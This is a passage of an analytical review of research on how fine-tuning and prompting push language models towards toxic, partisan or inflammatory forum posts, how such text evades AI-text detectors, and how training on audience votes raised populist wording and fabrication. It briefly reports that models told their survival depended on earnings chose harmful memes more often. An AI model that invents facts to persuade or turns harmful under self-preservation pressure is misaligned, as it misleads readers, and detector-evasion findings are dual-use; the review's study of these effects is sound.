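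The figure of 3.54 billion is only about half of the model's real size. Users on Hugging Face's forum worked out why in a thread called *Less Trainable Parameters after quantization*. The software packs two four-bit weights into one byte, and the program that reports the total counts each byte as one weight. The true total is about 6.78 billion, so LoRA trained 0.59% of the weights.

The misprint does not affect the ratings. More seriously, the paper describes two incompatible training set-ups, with different learning rates, numbers of epochs, batch sizes and hardware. The learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the number of epochs (passes through the training examples) largely determine how much the model changes. With more training, the model would lose more of its politeness and write more like the forums. Without knowing which set-up produced the rated replies, readers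 cannot tell whether the fine-tuned model scored lower because Reddit users are less provocative than the prompt or because the training was too brief. The paper also does not explain where some rows in one of its tables come from.

Other researchers have documented similar training in enough detail to repeat it. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small IBM model on comments from 112 subreddits about life in cities. They give the rank (16), learning rate (0.00001), effective batch size (16) and number of epochs (one), and they published their code. They also measured how much the emotional tone of the model's replies differed from that of real ones, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The original model scored 0.30 and the fine-tuned versions scored between 0.07 and 0.11. The subject was not politics, but the result fits the idea that fine-tuning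 moves a model towards the tone of the forum it is trained on, whatever that tone is.

### A later test on political subreddits

No replication or revised version of the experiment seems to have appeared, and Ghaffari and colleagues still cited the original preprint in 2026. The closest later test had the opposite aim, to calm arguments. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) studied counterspeech, replies that challenge a toxic comment and try to restore a civil discussion. The researchers used LLaMA-2 13B, a larger relative of the model in the 2025 experiment. They trained some versions on examples of counterspeech and others on the same examples plus several thousand comment-reply pairs from five political subreddits. Each version answered 128 toxic comments, and the prompt always asked for a respectful reply.

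The researchers counted a reply as toxic if it scored above 0.5 on Perspective. None of the original model's 128 replies did. After training on one set of counterspeech examples, 0.8% of replies were toxic, and adding the Reddit pairs raised this to 13.3%. Across all the versions they tried, adding Reddit pairs multiplied the odds of a toxic reply by 4.7. About 19% of the Reddit pairs were above the toxicity threshold, so the model picked up a good part of the forums' rudeness despite being asked to be respectful.

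The toxicity came from the training rather than the content of the prompts. Some prompts included earlier comments by the person the model was answering, which might have led it to copy that person's style. But among the Reddit-trained versions, toxicity was slightly lower with these comments (7.6%) than without them (9.9%).

This seems to contradict the 2025 ratings, in which the fine-tuned model was less provocative than the original. The prompts may explain the difference, since one asked for engaging replies and the other for respectful ones. If fine-tuning makes a model write more like an ordinary Reddit user and follow its prompt less closely, it should make replies duller when the prompt asks for engaging ones and ruder when it asks for respectful ones. The two studies cannot settle the question because one measured raters' impressions and the other measured rude wording.

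Cima and colleagues found direct evidence that their fine-tuned models followed the prompt less closely. They checked whether each reply contained any sign of moderation, such as an appeal to the forum's standards or a request to the other person. Given the same prompt, context and comments, the original model always included such a sign, while a version trained on both counterspeech and Reddit pairs left it out 90.6% of the time. This was partly because many of the counterspeech examples argue with a toxic comment without addressing its author. The fine-tuned models' replies were also shorter, averaging 17 tokens compared with 73 for the original model.

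People's ratings partly matched the 2025 result on credibility. About 4,800 people judged replies from seven versions, and they found the fine-tuned ones more human but less suitable and less likely to persuade. They saw only 20 typical replies from each version, none above the toxicity threshold, so the ratings don't measure how people would have reacted to the toxic replies. Agreement between raters was also close to zero, with an average of 0.004 on Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows for many raters. Averaging the ratings of thousands of people can offset much of this disagreement, but 16 raters are too few for that.

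### What a stronger version would need

A stronger version of the Reddit experiment would measure anger and interest separately. Raters would score how likely a reply was to annoy the person it answered, and then how much it made the raters themselves want to join the discussion. The study would use at least 150 comments, with several replies from each version of the model, and would report every average with its margin of error.

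The training would also need to vary. Researchers could train the same model for different lengths of time to see whether provocativeness rises steadily or levels off once the model matches the forum. They could also train one copy on hostile threads and another on calm threads from the same subreddits to see how much the effect depends on the hostility of the examples. If both copies became more provocative, the likely cause would be the loss of the model's polite default.

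The comparison should include several prompts, with at least one neutral request and one that describes the forum's usual tone. To find out how the replies affect readers, researchers would also have to show them to volunteers, record the volunteers' written answers, and measure their anger and their feelings towards the other side.

The experiment would also need a newer model. Cima and colleagues repeated their automatic measurements with Qwen3-8B, a more recent open-weight model that follows instructions better than LLaMA-2. Its scores differed from LLaMA-2's on all seven measures but were better on only some. A model that follows instructions more closely might benefit more from a prompt, but it might also lose more when fine-tuning weakens that ability.

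## Training on partisan text compared with prompting

Without special prompts or further training, chat models tend to make arguments less heated. In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 12,200 tweets and 10,900 Reddit comments about climate change. In one task, the models received a post with no instruction and replied to it. In the other, they continued the post as if they were its author. Software then labelled each text as neutral or as expressing one of six emotions.

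More than half of Gemma's replies to Reddit comments were neutral, whatever emotion the comment expressed. Its continuations matched the comment's emotion more often, with 34% of angry comments getting an angry continuation and 38% of fearful comments a fearful one. Claude and Llama 3.3 also leaned towards neutral, Llama 3.3 more so than its predecessor.

The replies probably exaggerate the effect, because the study compares each reply with the comment it answers, and people sometimes answer angry comments calmly too. The continuations are a fairer test, since there the model takes the author's place, and they also shifted towards neutral. Only this general drift is safe to use, because the results for single emotions are less reliable. The table that compares models with people has the same seven rows for Reddit and Twitter but labels them with different emotions, so at least one set of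 labels must be wrong. The discussion also reports increases in anger and fear.

This calm comes largely from instruction tuning. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), base versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral copied the tone of offensive prompts, and a classifier sometimes rated their output as more than 98% likely to be toxic. The instruction-tuned versions had much lower scores, in some cases by over 30%, but the scores did not fall to zero.

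A hostile conversation can still shift a finished chatbot away from its default behaviour. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of the chatbot Grok's public replies on X, found that Grok rarely wrote toxic replies unprompted. It did so when users asked for a character or a style, or when it picked up the tone of the person it was answering. None of the replies counted as severely toxic.

### GPT-3.5 after Twitter and Reddit

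Churina and Jaidka tested how training on political arguments affects this default. They fine-tuned three copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model. They trained one on about 2,900 Twitter replies to members of the US Congress and another on about 1,400 posts from r/ChangeMyView, a closely moderated subreddit where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They trained the third on both sets. Among posts that engaged with someone else's view, human coders had marked 43.9% of those on Twitter as uncivil, compared with 29.5% on Reddit.

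For comparison, the original model received a few-shot prompt with sample posts. These are the average toxicity scores from Perspective:

| Source of posts | Human posts | Original model, few-shot prompt | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.194 | 0.082 | 0.180 |
| Reddit | 0.180 | 0.064 | 0.210 |
| Both | 0.187 | 0.073 | 0.176 |

In the paper's first column, "baseline" means text written by people, not the output of an untrained model. The paper's text and one of its figure captions make this clear.

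Fine-tuning therefore made the model two to three times as toxic as few-shot prompting did, which raised it to about the human level. The abstract's claim that training on both platforms "amplifies adversarial tone and toxicity" suggests a stronger result. The model trained on both scored slightly below the human posts, so "amplifies" is accurate only in comparison with the prompted model.

Only the Reddit-trained model scored above people, and the paper overstates the size of that difference. It gives an effect size of d = 0.8, where Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by their typical standard deviation. The standard deviations in the table are 0.16 for the model and 0.14 for the human posts, so

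d = (0.210 − 0.180) / √((0.16² + 0.14²) / 2) ≈ 0.2.

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. A value of 0.2 also falls below the 0.3 that Churina and Jaidka required before marking a difference in the table. The same calculation reproduces their figure of 0.3 for the drop in respect, so the method is probably not the problem. Comparing the model trained on both platforms with the few-shot prompt does give a value close to 0.8 (0.82). Churina and Jaidka may have copied the wrong figure, but there isn't enough information in the paper to confirm this.

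Compared with few-shot prompting, fine-tuning has an effect size of 0.6 for Twitter data, 1.2 for Reddit data and 0.8 for both combined. These medium to large effects are the paper's best evidence that training on political posts changes a model's tone.

The results were similar when Churina and Jaidka had a language model score how strongly each text disagreed with or criticised another view, from 0 to 12. These scores agreed closely with human annotators' scores. GPT-3.5 trained on Twitter posts averaged 8.22, close to the 8.06 for human Twitter posts. Without this training, it averaged 1.76 with a plain request and 1.04 with sample posts.

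Fine-tuning also made the posts more varied. The original model's Twitter-style posts nearly all had the same inquiring tone, averaging 0.91 on Perspective's curiosity score with a standard deviation of only 0.03. The fine-tuned model averaged 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.30, closer to people's average of 0.32 and standard deviation of 0.27. Cima and colleagues found similar uniformity in their models without fine-tuning, where 90% of replies contained at least one stock phrase of the kind moderators use.

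### Politeness prompts and cleaner data

Churina and Jaidka tried two ways to keep the tone civil, asking for politeness in the prompt and removing uncivil posts from the training data.

The average toxicity scores for the politeness prompts cover only the original model, which had little toxicity to remove. With a plain request, its score fell from 0.072 to 0.066. With sample posts, it rose from 0.073 to 0.076. A finer breakdown shows fewer direct attacks and less spam, but about the same amount of sarcasm and incoherence. Some posts mixed polite and hostile language. One invited everyone to work together for more accountable government, then added hashtags calling a politician a crook and urging people to vote her out.

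Cleaning the data did not remove the adversarial tone from the Twitter-trained model either, probably because hostility, like ragebait, doesn't need uncivil words. For example, an incivility filter would keep a Twitter post asking a member of Congress why they are sponsoring a bill to stop an investigation. A model trained on thousands of such posts will learn to make accusations in civil language.

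*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested a less obvious fix, which is to ask for the unwanted behaviour during training. The researchers trained Qwen-2-7B, a small open-weight model, on 24,000 replies from r/ChangeMyView that they had selected for being both persuasive and toxic. They added an instruction asking for a mean reply during training and left it out when they used the model afterwards. The idea is that the instruction already makes hostile text more probable, so training does less to change how the model writes without it. Four of the five instructions they tried led to lower harassment scores than an existing method that adds a safety instruction only after training. The technique can help a developer who wants to learn from rude but useful data, but it doesn't prevent someone from deliberately training a model to be rude.

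### Imitating a real person through a prompt

In Churina and Jaidka's experiment, the model still wrote calm text when its prompt included sample posts. Nudo and colleagues got a different result with prompts that described the user to imitate. Using data from X about the 2024 US presidential election, they had six models reply as 1,186 users to posts those users had answered. One kind of prompt gave only the user's political leaning, as a number from −1 (Democratic) to +1 (Republican). The other gave the user's name, profile text and 30 past posts, without the number.

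The models wrote far more partisan replies when the prompt included a user's past posts. When DeepSeek imitated Republicans, about 45% of its replies supported the Republican side if the prompt gave only the user's political leaning, and 95% did if it included past posts. Past posts also made its imitations of neutral users more partisan, reducing the share of neutral replies from 71% to 13%.

Nudo and colleagues measure this with a score for ideological consistency. Each user has a leaning C, rounded to −1, 0 or +1, and each reply gets a score s of −1, 0 or +1. Then

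consistency = 1 − average of |C − s| / 2.

A Republican user who writes 20 replies in support of the party and 10 neutral ones has a consistency of 1 − 5/30, or 0.83, because each neutral reply loses half a point. A model that supports the party in all 30 replies scores a perfect 1 but is a worse copy of that user, so a score above the human one is a sign of exaggeration. With past posts in the prompt, the larger Mistral and DeepSeek models exaggerated in this way, while the larger Gemini model came closest to the real users.

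The models also exaggerated people's use of emojis and hashtags. Only about 13% of the human replies contained an emoji and 4% a hashtag, while Mistral used them in nearly half of its replies. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji almost 20 times as often as people did. The models caricatured users on both sides, but they caricatured users on the right more.

Toxicity also rose. About 5% of the users' own replies scored above 0.6 on Perspective. The models wrote few such replies when given only a user's leaning, and more when given the user's past posts, with Google's models exceeding the human share. The other models stayed below it, but nearly all of them tended to be more toxic than the user they were imitating when Nudo and colleagues ranked each reply against that user's 30 posts. Both results can be true because most users are rarely rude. If all of a user's posts score below 0.2, a reply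 that scores 0.3 is more toxic than any of them but still below the 0.6 threshold.

Some of the overshoot in that ranking may come from comparing replies with posts in general, since people may be ruder when they answer someone than when they post. Ranking the users' real replies in the same way would show how much. Nudo and colleagues argue that the exaggeration comes from how the models were trained and not from the prompts. But they tried only one prompt of each kind, and the prompt that included past posts presented them as a demonstration of the user's personality, which may itself lead the models to exaggerate.

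Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, compared the effect of the persona in the prompt with the effect of the model. Four small models each took on eight invented personas and replied in 180 discussions from r/ChangeMyView, producing 11,520 replies with no refusals. The choice of model accounted for about 5% or less of the variation in how well replies fitted the persona and its ideology. Differences between personas were much larger, even within one ideology. In replies to opponents, one far-right persona with an aggressive manner produced extreme content 94% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, while another with an analytical manner did so 37% to 67% of the time.

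Far-left and far-right personas also gave more extreme replies when they answered a comment that argued against the opening post of a discussion. Depending on the model, 69% to 85% of these replies counted as extreme, compared with 42% to 64% of replies to the opening post itself. This matters for online comments, where most political replies go to somebody who has just said something contentious.

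Part of the increase may come from the judge. Olejnik used a Qwen model to score every reply, with no human raters, and the same model had written a quarter of the replies. It could see the persona description and, in the second condition, the opposing comment too, which may have made the same wording look more partisan. "Extreme" here means strong ideological wording with recognisable cues, so the figures don't measure how many readers the replies would anger.

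### Who can spot the machine

The paper on the Reddit experiment with LLaMA-2 described the model's comments as often indistinguishable from human ones. Pagan and colleagues tested that kind of claim by training a classifier to tell their nine models' replies from human ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

They compared five methods, each building on the one before. The first was a plain request, the second added a description of the user, the third added ten of the user's past replies, the fourth added related posts by the same user, and the fifth also fine-tuned the model. The description made little difference, and with it the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model. Adding past replies lowered its accuracy by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding related posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning made some models easier to detect. Even when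 the team generated 20 replies and kept the one that looked most human, the classifier was generally right 70% to 80% of the time.

Toxicity and emotional tone remained among the best clues. As the models got better at hashtags and emojis, toxicity became more important to the classifier on X and Reddit. Importance is relative, so it could rise as the other clues weakened even if the gap in toxicity didn't grow. It also doesn't show whether a model's text was too mild or too harsh.

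The models learned to sound like forum users without learning what a particular user would say. Replies that passed more easily for human tended to be less similar in meaning to the real user's reply. On Reddit, the typical similarity fell from 0.25 with the description alone to 0.20 with the best method.

People did much worse than the classifier. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) showed 203 participants a Reddit post followed by two discussions of the same length, one real and one written by a model. The models had only a simple instruction to behave like Reddit users. Participants picked the human discussion in 61% of 1,205 judgements, with 66% correct when the model was GPT-4o and 56% when it was Llama 3 70B.

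The gap in accuracy between people and software is larger than these percentages suggest, because the people chose between two texts, which is easier than judging one at a time as the software did. Under a standard model of such choices, someone who picks correctly from 61% of pairs would judge about 58% of single texts correctly, while a classifier that is right about 75% of single texts would pick correctly from about 83% of pairs. The comparison is rough because one study used whole discussions and the other used single replies.

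Both findings can be true because the classifier had thousands of labelled examples and the participants had none. It can learn that machine replies use slightly longer words on average, a difference too small to notice in any one reply. A person reading two discussions can only judge whether each seems plausible, and both usually do. The participants who did best seem to have noticed some of the same things as the software. When Bouleimen and colleagues asked them afterwards how they had decided, 49% of the 58 most accurate mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humour, while 21% mentioned formality and 14% mentioned politeness.

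Fine-tuning looks more powerful in another experiment. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, trained four models on up to 2,000 tweets about random subjects, then had them write about 11 contentious topics, including abortion and Brexit. Training reduced a classifier's accuracy at recognising GPT-4o's tweets from 99.9% to 71.6%. The accuracy of GPTZero, a commercial detector, fell from 94.5% to 49.4%, which is no better than guessing, and people's accuracy fell from 61.2% to 53.9%.

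These results are closer to Pagan and colleagues' than they seem. A trained classifier ended up at about 72% in one study and between 70% and 80% in the other, but the starting points differed. Dawkins and colleagues gave their untrained model only a topic and a point of view, so training could add a lot. Pagan and colleagues fine-tuned only models that already had past replies and related posts in the prompt, which had removed much of the difference, so their result is weak evidence about fine-tuning with a bare prompt.

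Both figures also depend on the defender being able to train a classifier on output from the model in use. Someone who fine-tunes a model privately has no reason to share it. When Dawkins and colleagues trained classifiers on text from the original models and tested them on text from the fine-tuned ones, accuracy was about 50% to 56%.

Even 75% accuracy would be little help in moderating single comments. Suppose one comment in 20 is machine-written and the detector is right 75% of the time about both kinds. Out of 2,000 comments, it would flag 75 of the 100 machine-written ones and 475 of the 1,900 human ones, so only about one flagged comment in seven would be machine-written. Judging an account by many comments would help, but less than if the detector's errors were independent, because it would repeatedly misclassify a person with a formal style. Olejnik suggests looking for accounts whose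 tone stays unusually stable across subjects. This still needs testing on real users, some of whom also write very consistently.

All these figures come from models now well behind the best available. Pagan and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than smaller ones, but that doesn't show how today's leading models would perform.

### What fine-tuning adds to a good prompt

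The clearest way to see what fine-tuning adds is to give the original and the fine-tuned model the same detailed prompt. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, using three small instruction-tuned models to predict how a particular person would reply to a post on X or an article on a Luxembourg news site. The prompt contained a description of the person and up to 29 of their earlier replies. For each language, the researchers trained on 3,800 users and tested on 650 others.

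Fine-tuning mostly improved the length and wording of the replies. In English, Llama 3.1's replies went from 11% too long to 4% too short, and its BLEU score, which measures wording shared with the real reply, rose from 0.053 to 0.083. The distance in meaning from the real reply, where 0 is identical, fell only from 0.420 to 0.397. In German, the wording improved and the meaning stayed about the same. In Luxembourgish, which the models knew less well, the distance in meaning grew from 0.579 to 0.605. After training, adding a description of the person to their earlier replies did not improve the results.

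Schwager and colleagues did not measure hostility, but some of their examples are relevant to it. In one, a user had responded to a complaint about "woke" sweets by saying they had never much liked them. The original model's reply included swearing and called someone a loser, whereas the fine-tuned model's reply was nearly the same as the user's. In another, someone grumbled about a pointless meeting and the real user laughed along. The original model's reply was sympathetic, but the fine-tuned model's reply told the person to be grateful for having a job. Fine-tuning therefore made the first reply milder and the second harsher. A handful of examples can't show which happens more often, but they are a reason not to assume that fine-tuning always makes replies angrier.

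*Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) measured emotion directly, using posts by politicians and replies from their followers. A small Llama model's English replies matched the emotions in real ones better after fine-tuning, with a score of 0.479, than when it was prompted with past replies, with a score of 0.336. Dawkins and colleagues found that training also raised GPT-4o's use of offensive language, from somewhat less than people's to about the same. Their training tweets were on random subjects, so a model can become more offensive without being trained specifically on political abuse.

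Fine-tuning, then, mainly adds the ordinary tone of the people in the training data, including their usual amount of rudeness. It also saves effort, because the tone persists when the prompt contains only a topic. How rude the model becomes depends on the data. Churina and Jaidka's models ended up near the average for posts that were mostly civil, and a collection chosen for its hostility would give a model a ruder average to match.

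There is much weaker evidence that fine-tuning makes text more provocative than a good prompt does. With prompts alone, Nudo and colleagues' models became more partisan than the people they imitated, and most of Olejnik's far-left and far-right replies contained extreme content. In the LLaMA-2 experiment, the prompted original model also had the highest average score for provocativeness. Restricting fine-tuning might make it harder to produce comments that blend into a forum, but it would do little to stop someone who only wants inflammatory ones.

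## Training a model to win votes or engagement

The fine-tuned models described so far learned mostly from text that people had written, and their tone usually moved towards the tone of that text. A model can also become more inflammatory without inflammatory examples or instructions, if it learns from an audience's choices. The model writes several messages, the audience picks the one it prefers, and the model trains on the chosen messages. If the audience even slightly prefers harsher messages, the model will learn to write more of them.

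### Learning from the winners

Suppose a candidate for the town council asks a model for leaflets, and 30% of its drafts attack an opponent. The model writes the drafts in pairs, and voters choose between them. When only one draft in a pair contains an attack, voters choose it 60% of the time. If the drafts are independent, both contain an attack in 9% of pairs and exactly one does in 42%, so the share of winners with an attack is

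0.09 + 0.42 × 0.6 = 0.342.

A model that learns to write like the winners will therefore attack opponents in about 34% of its drafts. A second round with new drafts would raise this to about 39%.

Researchers call the simplest version of this method rejection fine-tuning, because it throws away the losing messages. If a is the source material, such as the candidate's biography, and m_w is the message that most of the audience preferred, training minimises the loss

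L_RFT = −average of log P(m_w | a).

The loss is small when the model assigns the winning messages a high probability. The method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the model wrote the examples itself. The audience affects training only by deciding which messages stay in the data. A narrow win counts as much as a unanimous one, and the model gets no information about why a message won.

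El and Zou introduced a variant, text feedback, that adds the audience's reasons. Each audience member comments on both messages before choosing, and the model also learns to predict these comments:

L_TFB = L_RFT − λ × average of [log P(t₁ | a, m₁, m₂) + … + log P(t₂₀ | a, m₁, m₂)].

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two messages, t₁ to t₂₀ are the comments of 20 audience members, and λ is the weight given to the comments, which El and Zou set to 1. A comment gives the model more to learn from than a vote does. For example, an audience member might write that the part about schools was good but the ending was vague.

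### Three contests before a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, published in October 2025, El and Zou used both methods to train two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each task, El and Zou trained the models on 1,024 products, candidates or articles and tested them on another 1,024. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the source.

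GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played all 20 members of the audience, each with a different persona. The two sample personas in the paper are fictional characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

Training made the models slightly more popular with this audience. In head-to-head elections against its untrained version, Llama won 54.9% of the time after text feedback, and Qwen won 53.0%. A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for harmful content:

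| Task and type of content | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| Elections: populist language | Llama | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| Elections: "disinformation" | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections: "disinformation" | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media: "disinformation" | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
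| Social media: "disinformation" | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful acts | Qwen | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful acts | Llama | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The abstract reports relative increases, which sound much larger than the absolute ones. Its "12.5% more populist rhetoric" refers to Qwen's rise from 26.7% to 30.0%, or about three more speeches in every hundred. Its "188.6% more disinformation" refers to Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% on social media, or about three more posts in every hundred.

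"Disinformation" here includes careless errors as well as deliberate lies, because GPT-4o looked for any number that was missing from the source. For example, the source reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. Training for persuasion can have a similar side effect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding a model only for changing a simulated juror's belief increased its fabrications more than fourfold.

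El and Zou used GPT-4o to detect populism from charged phrases such as "the system is broken". This measure is closer to provocation, since such phrases often blame an opponent. In one example, the untrained model praised the candidate as a defender of the Constitution, while the trained versions accused the left of attacking it. El and Zou did not measure whether the speeches would make anyone angry.

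### Checking the headline figures

The abstract's sentence on elections combines results from two different models. It pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 12.5% more populist rhetoric and 22.3% more disinformation. The vote gain comes from Llama with text feedback, while both increases come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. These are the figures that belong together:

| Model and method | Gain in vote share | Relative rise in populism | Relative rise in "disinformation" |
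|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, text feedback | 4.9 points | 8.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 points | 12.5% | 22.3% |

The abstract's sentence on sales also mixes results, this time from two training methods. It pairs Llama's 6.3% gain, which came from rejection fine-tuning, with the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation from text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The figures in the sentence on social media all come from Qwen with text feedback. That sentence leaves out Llama, whose "disinformation" fell with both methods even though its posts became more popular.

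The rise in populism is more consistent than the rise in "disinformation". El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. Populist language increased again for both models and both methods, with an average relative increase of 19.3%, while the average change in election "disinformation" was zero.

Each rise in populism is small enough to treat with caution. With 1,024 speeches from each version of a model, the margin of error on a difference of 3.3 points would be about 3.9 points if the two sets were independent. The real margin is probably smaller because both versions wrote about the same candidates. But populism rose in all eight comparisons across the two audiences, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

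It is less clear that the audience's preferences caused the rise. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, but any training on a model's own output might change its style. A comparison with a model trained on randomly picked drafts would have shown how much of the change came from the votes.

People judged only the sales task. El and Zou showed them 49 pairs of product descriptions, each with one written by Llama before training and one written after training with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 judgements (56.2%). The paper's significance test treats these judgements as independent, although they came from only 38 people. If judgements of the same pair had a correlation of 0.1, the margin of error would grow from 3.2 to about 5.4 percentage points and the result would still be significant, but it would not be significant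 if the correlation were 0.2.

The abstract's warning about elections is based entirely on GPT-4o-mini's choices. No real voters read the speeches, so the study cannot show that people prefer the more populist ones.

Prompts can also push a model towards harmful content without extra training. *MemeEconomy* (2026) found that telling ten models their survival depended on their earnings increased how often they chose harmful memes by an average of 14.8 percentage points. Preventing models from competing for attention in this way would require considering what operators tell them as well as how developers train them. Some companies already restrict the training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, it rejected the election data but let them train on the other two tasks.

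### Making news engaging while limiting its slant

A developer who expects this side effect can add a second goal to the training. Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) tried this in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, using 13,508 *New York Times* articles. GPT-4o-mini rated each article from 1 to 10 for how engaging and how politically divisive it was. The researchers call the second rating polarisation, although it describes the text and not a change in readers. Since the articles ranged from neutral to left-leaning, the rating mostly measures leftward slant.

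Among the original articles, each one-point increase in engagement was associated with an increase of about 1.07 points in polarisation, after controlling for topic. Asking GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the articles had a similar but smaller effect. In the "more engaging" versions, engagement rose from 7.7 to 9.0 and polarisation from 5.5 to 5.9. In the "less engaging" versions, both scores fell to about 3.1.

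Cheng and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B to do the rewriting. They first used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o-mini's more engaging versions. Next they used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of texts without a separate reward model. For an article x and a rewritten version y, let

s(y) = β log [P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)],

where P₀ is the probability from the model after the first step and β is a constant. A positive s(y) means that training has made the version more probable. If y_w is the more engaging version of a pair and y_l the less engaging one, the loss is

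L = −log σ(s(y_w) − s(y_l)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Training lowers this loss by making the engaging version more probable and the dull one less so, whatever their slant.

The multi-objective method adds a score r(y), learned from other comparisons, that is higher for less polarising text. The loss becomes

L = −log σ( [s(y_w) − s(y_l) − w_p(r(y_w) − r(y_l))] / w_e ),

where w_e and w_p are the weights on engagement and on low polarisation. In the main experiment, both were 0.5. If the engaging version is also the more polarising one, r(y_w) is lower than r(y_l). The extra term then makes the loss smaller from the start, so the model has less to gain by favouring that version. If the engaging version is the less polarising one, the term makes the loss larger and the model learns more from the pair.

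To avoid having GPT judge its own style, Cheng and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to score the results on 983 test articles. These are the average changes from the original articles:

| Training goal | Engagement | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | +2.57 | +1.75 |
| Engagement and low polarisation | +2.13 | +0.80 |

Adding the second goal cut the increase in polarisation by more than half and kept 83% of the gain in engagement. When the researchers started instead from a model fine-tuned on less polarising rewrites, training with both goals reduced polarisation by 0.78 points and left engagement almost unchanged.

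Changing the weights in the last step was a less efficient control and mattered less than the choice of examples in the first step. Across nine models, raising the weight on low polarisation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered polarisation by about 0.6 points and engagement by about 1.1.

The method worked partly by reducing provocative language. Gemini rated the articles on provocative language and 11 other features. In the original articles, provocative language correlated at 0.68 with polarisation but only 0.24 with engagement, so a model could use less of it without losing much appeal. The model trained on both goals used less provocative language than the model trained only for engagement and presented issues in a more balanced way.

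People's ratings broadly supported these results. However, the "more engaging" article in each training pair was the one GPT-4o-mini had written when prompted for something more engaging, and the label was not based on readers' behaviour. Llama may therefore have learned to reproduce GPT-4o-mini's version of an engaging article, which might not engage a news site's readers.

Another way to balance two goals is to leave the writing model unchanged and guide its choice of words as it writes. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) uses one guide model to make headlines attract more clicks and another to limit exaggeration.

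### Votes, clicks and comments from real people

An AI model can be wrong about what people will find engaging. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of email subject lines at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. In one comparison, ChatGPT's subject line got 56% as many clicks as a line that copied the first words of a user's post. Nextdoor then trained a reward model on real clicks to choose between the two kinds of line. Using it raised visits by 1%.

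AI models may also associate engagement with hostility more than people do. In *Polarization by Default* (2026), models chose posts to recommend from X, Reddit and Bluesky. The average toxicity of their choices was 0.095 above that of the posts on offer when they were prompted to choose engaging posts, and 0.087 below when they were prompted to choose informative ones. If a simulated audience has the same tendency, training a model on its choices will make the model harsher than training on real people's choices would.

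The best test with real votes points in that direction. Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, trained a reward model on about 400,000 Reddit comments from 14,000 communities. It learned to predict whether a comment would score at least 40% as many points as the comment it answered, and was right 71% of the time. They then used it to train six models from 70 million to 8 billion weights, once with ordinary chat prompts and once with Reddit conversations. The table gives each model's toxicity score on a standard test before training, and how much each kind of training changed it:

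| Model | Score before training | Change with chat prompts | Change with Reddit prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 0.058 | −0.017 | +0.012 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.068 | −0.030 | +0.010 |
| Llama 8B | 0.069 | +0.001 | +0.024 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.095 | −0.034 | −0.067 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.071 | −0.018 | −0.034 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.078 | −0.039 | −0.021 |

Rewarding the models for predicted upvotes made five of the six less toxic with chat prompts, but with Reddit prompts, toxicity rose in three models and fell in three. These were base models, which had little training in politeness for the reward to undo, so a finished chatbot might react differently.

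Scott and Roberts stress one side effect, a loss of accuracy. With chat prompts, scores on a test of common misconceptions fell for all six models. They write in the abstract that this happened "across all conditions", but the three Pythia models' scores improved with Reddit prompts.

Reddit users tend not to upvote hostile posts, which probably explains why training on upvotes did not make the models consistently more hostile. *The Language of Approval* (2025), an analysis of 11 million posts in 100 subreddits, found that toxicity reduced upvotes and awards after allowing for the author's reputation, the timing and the community.

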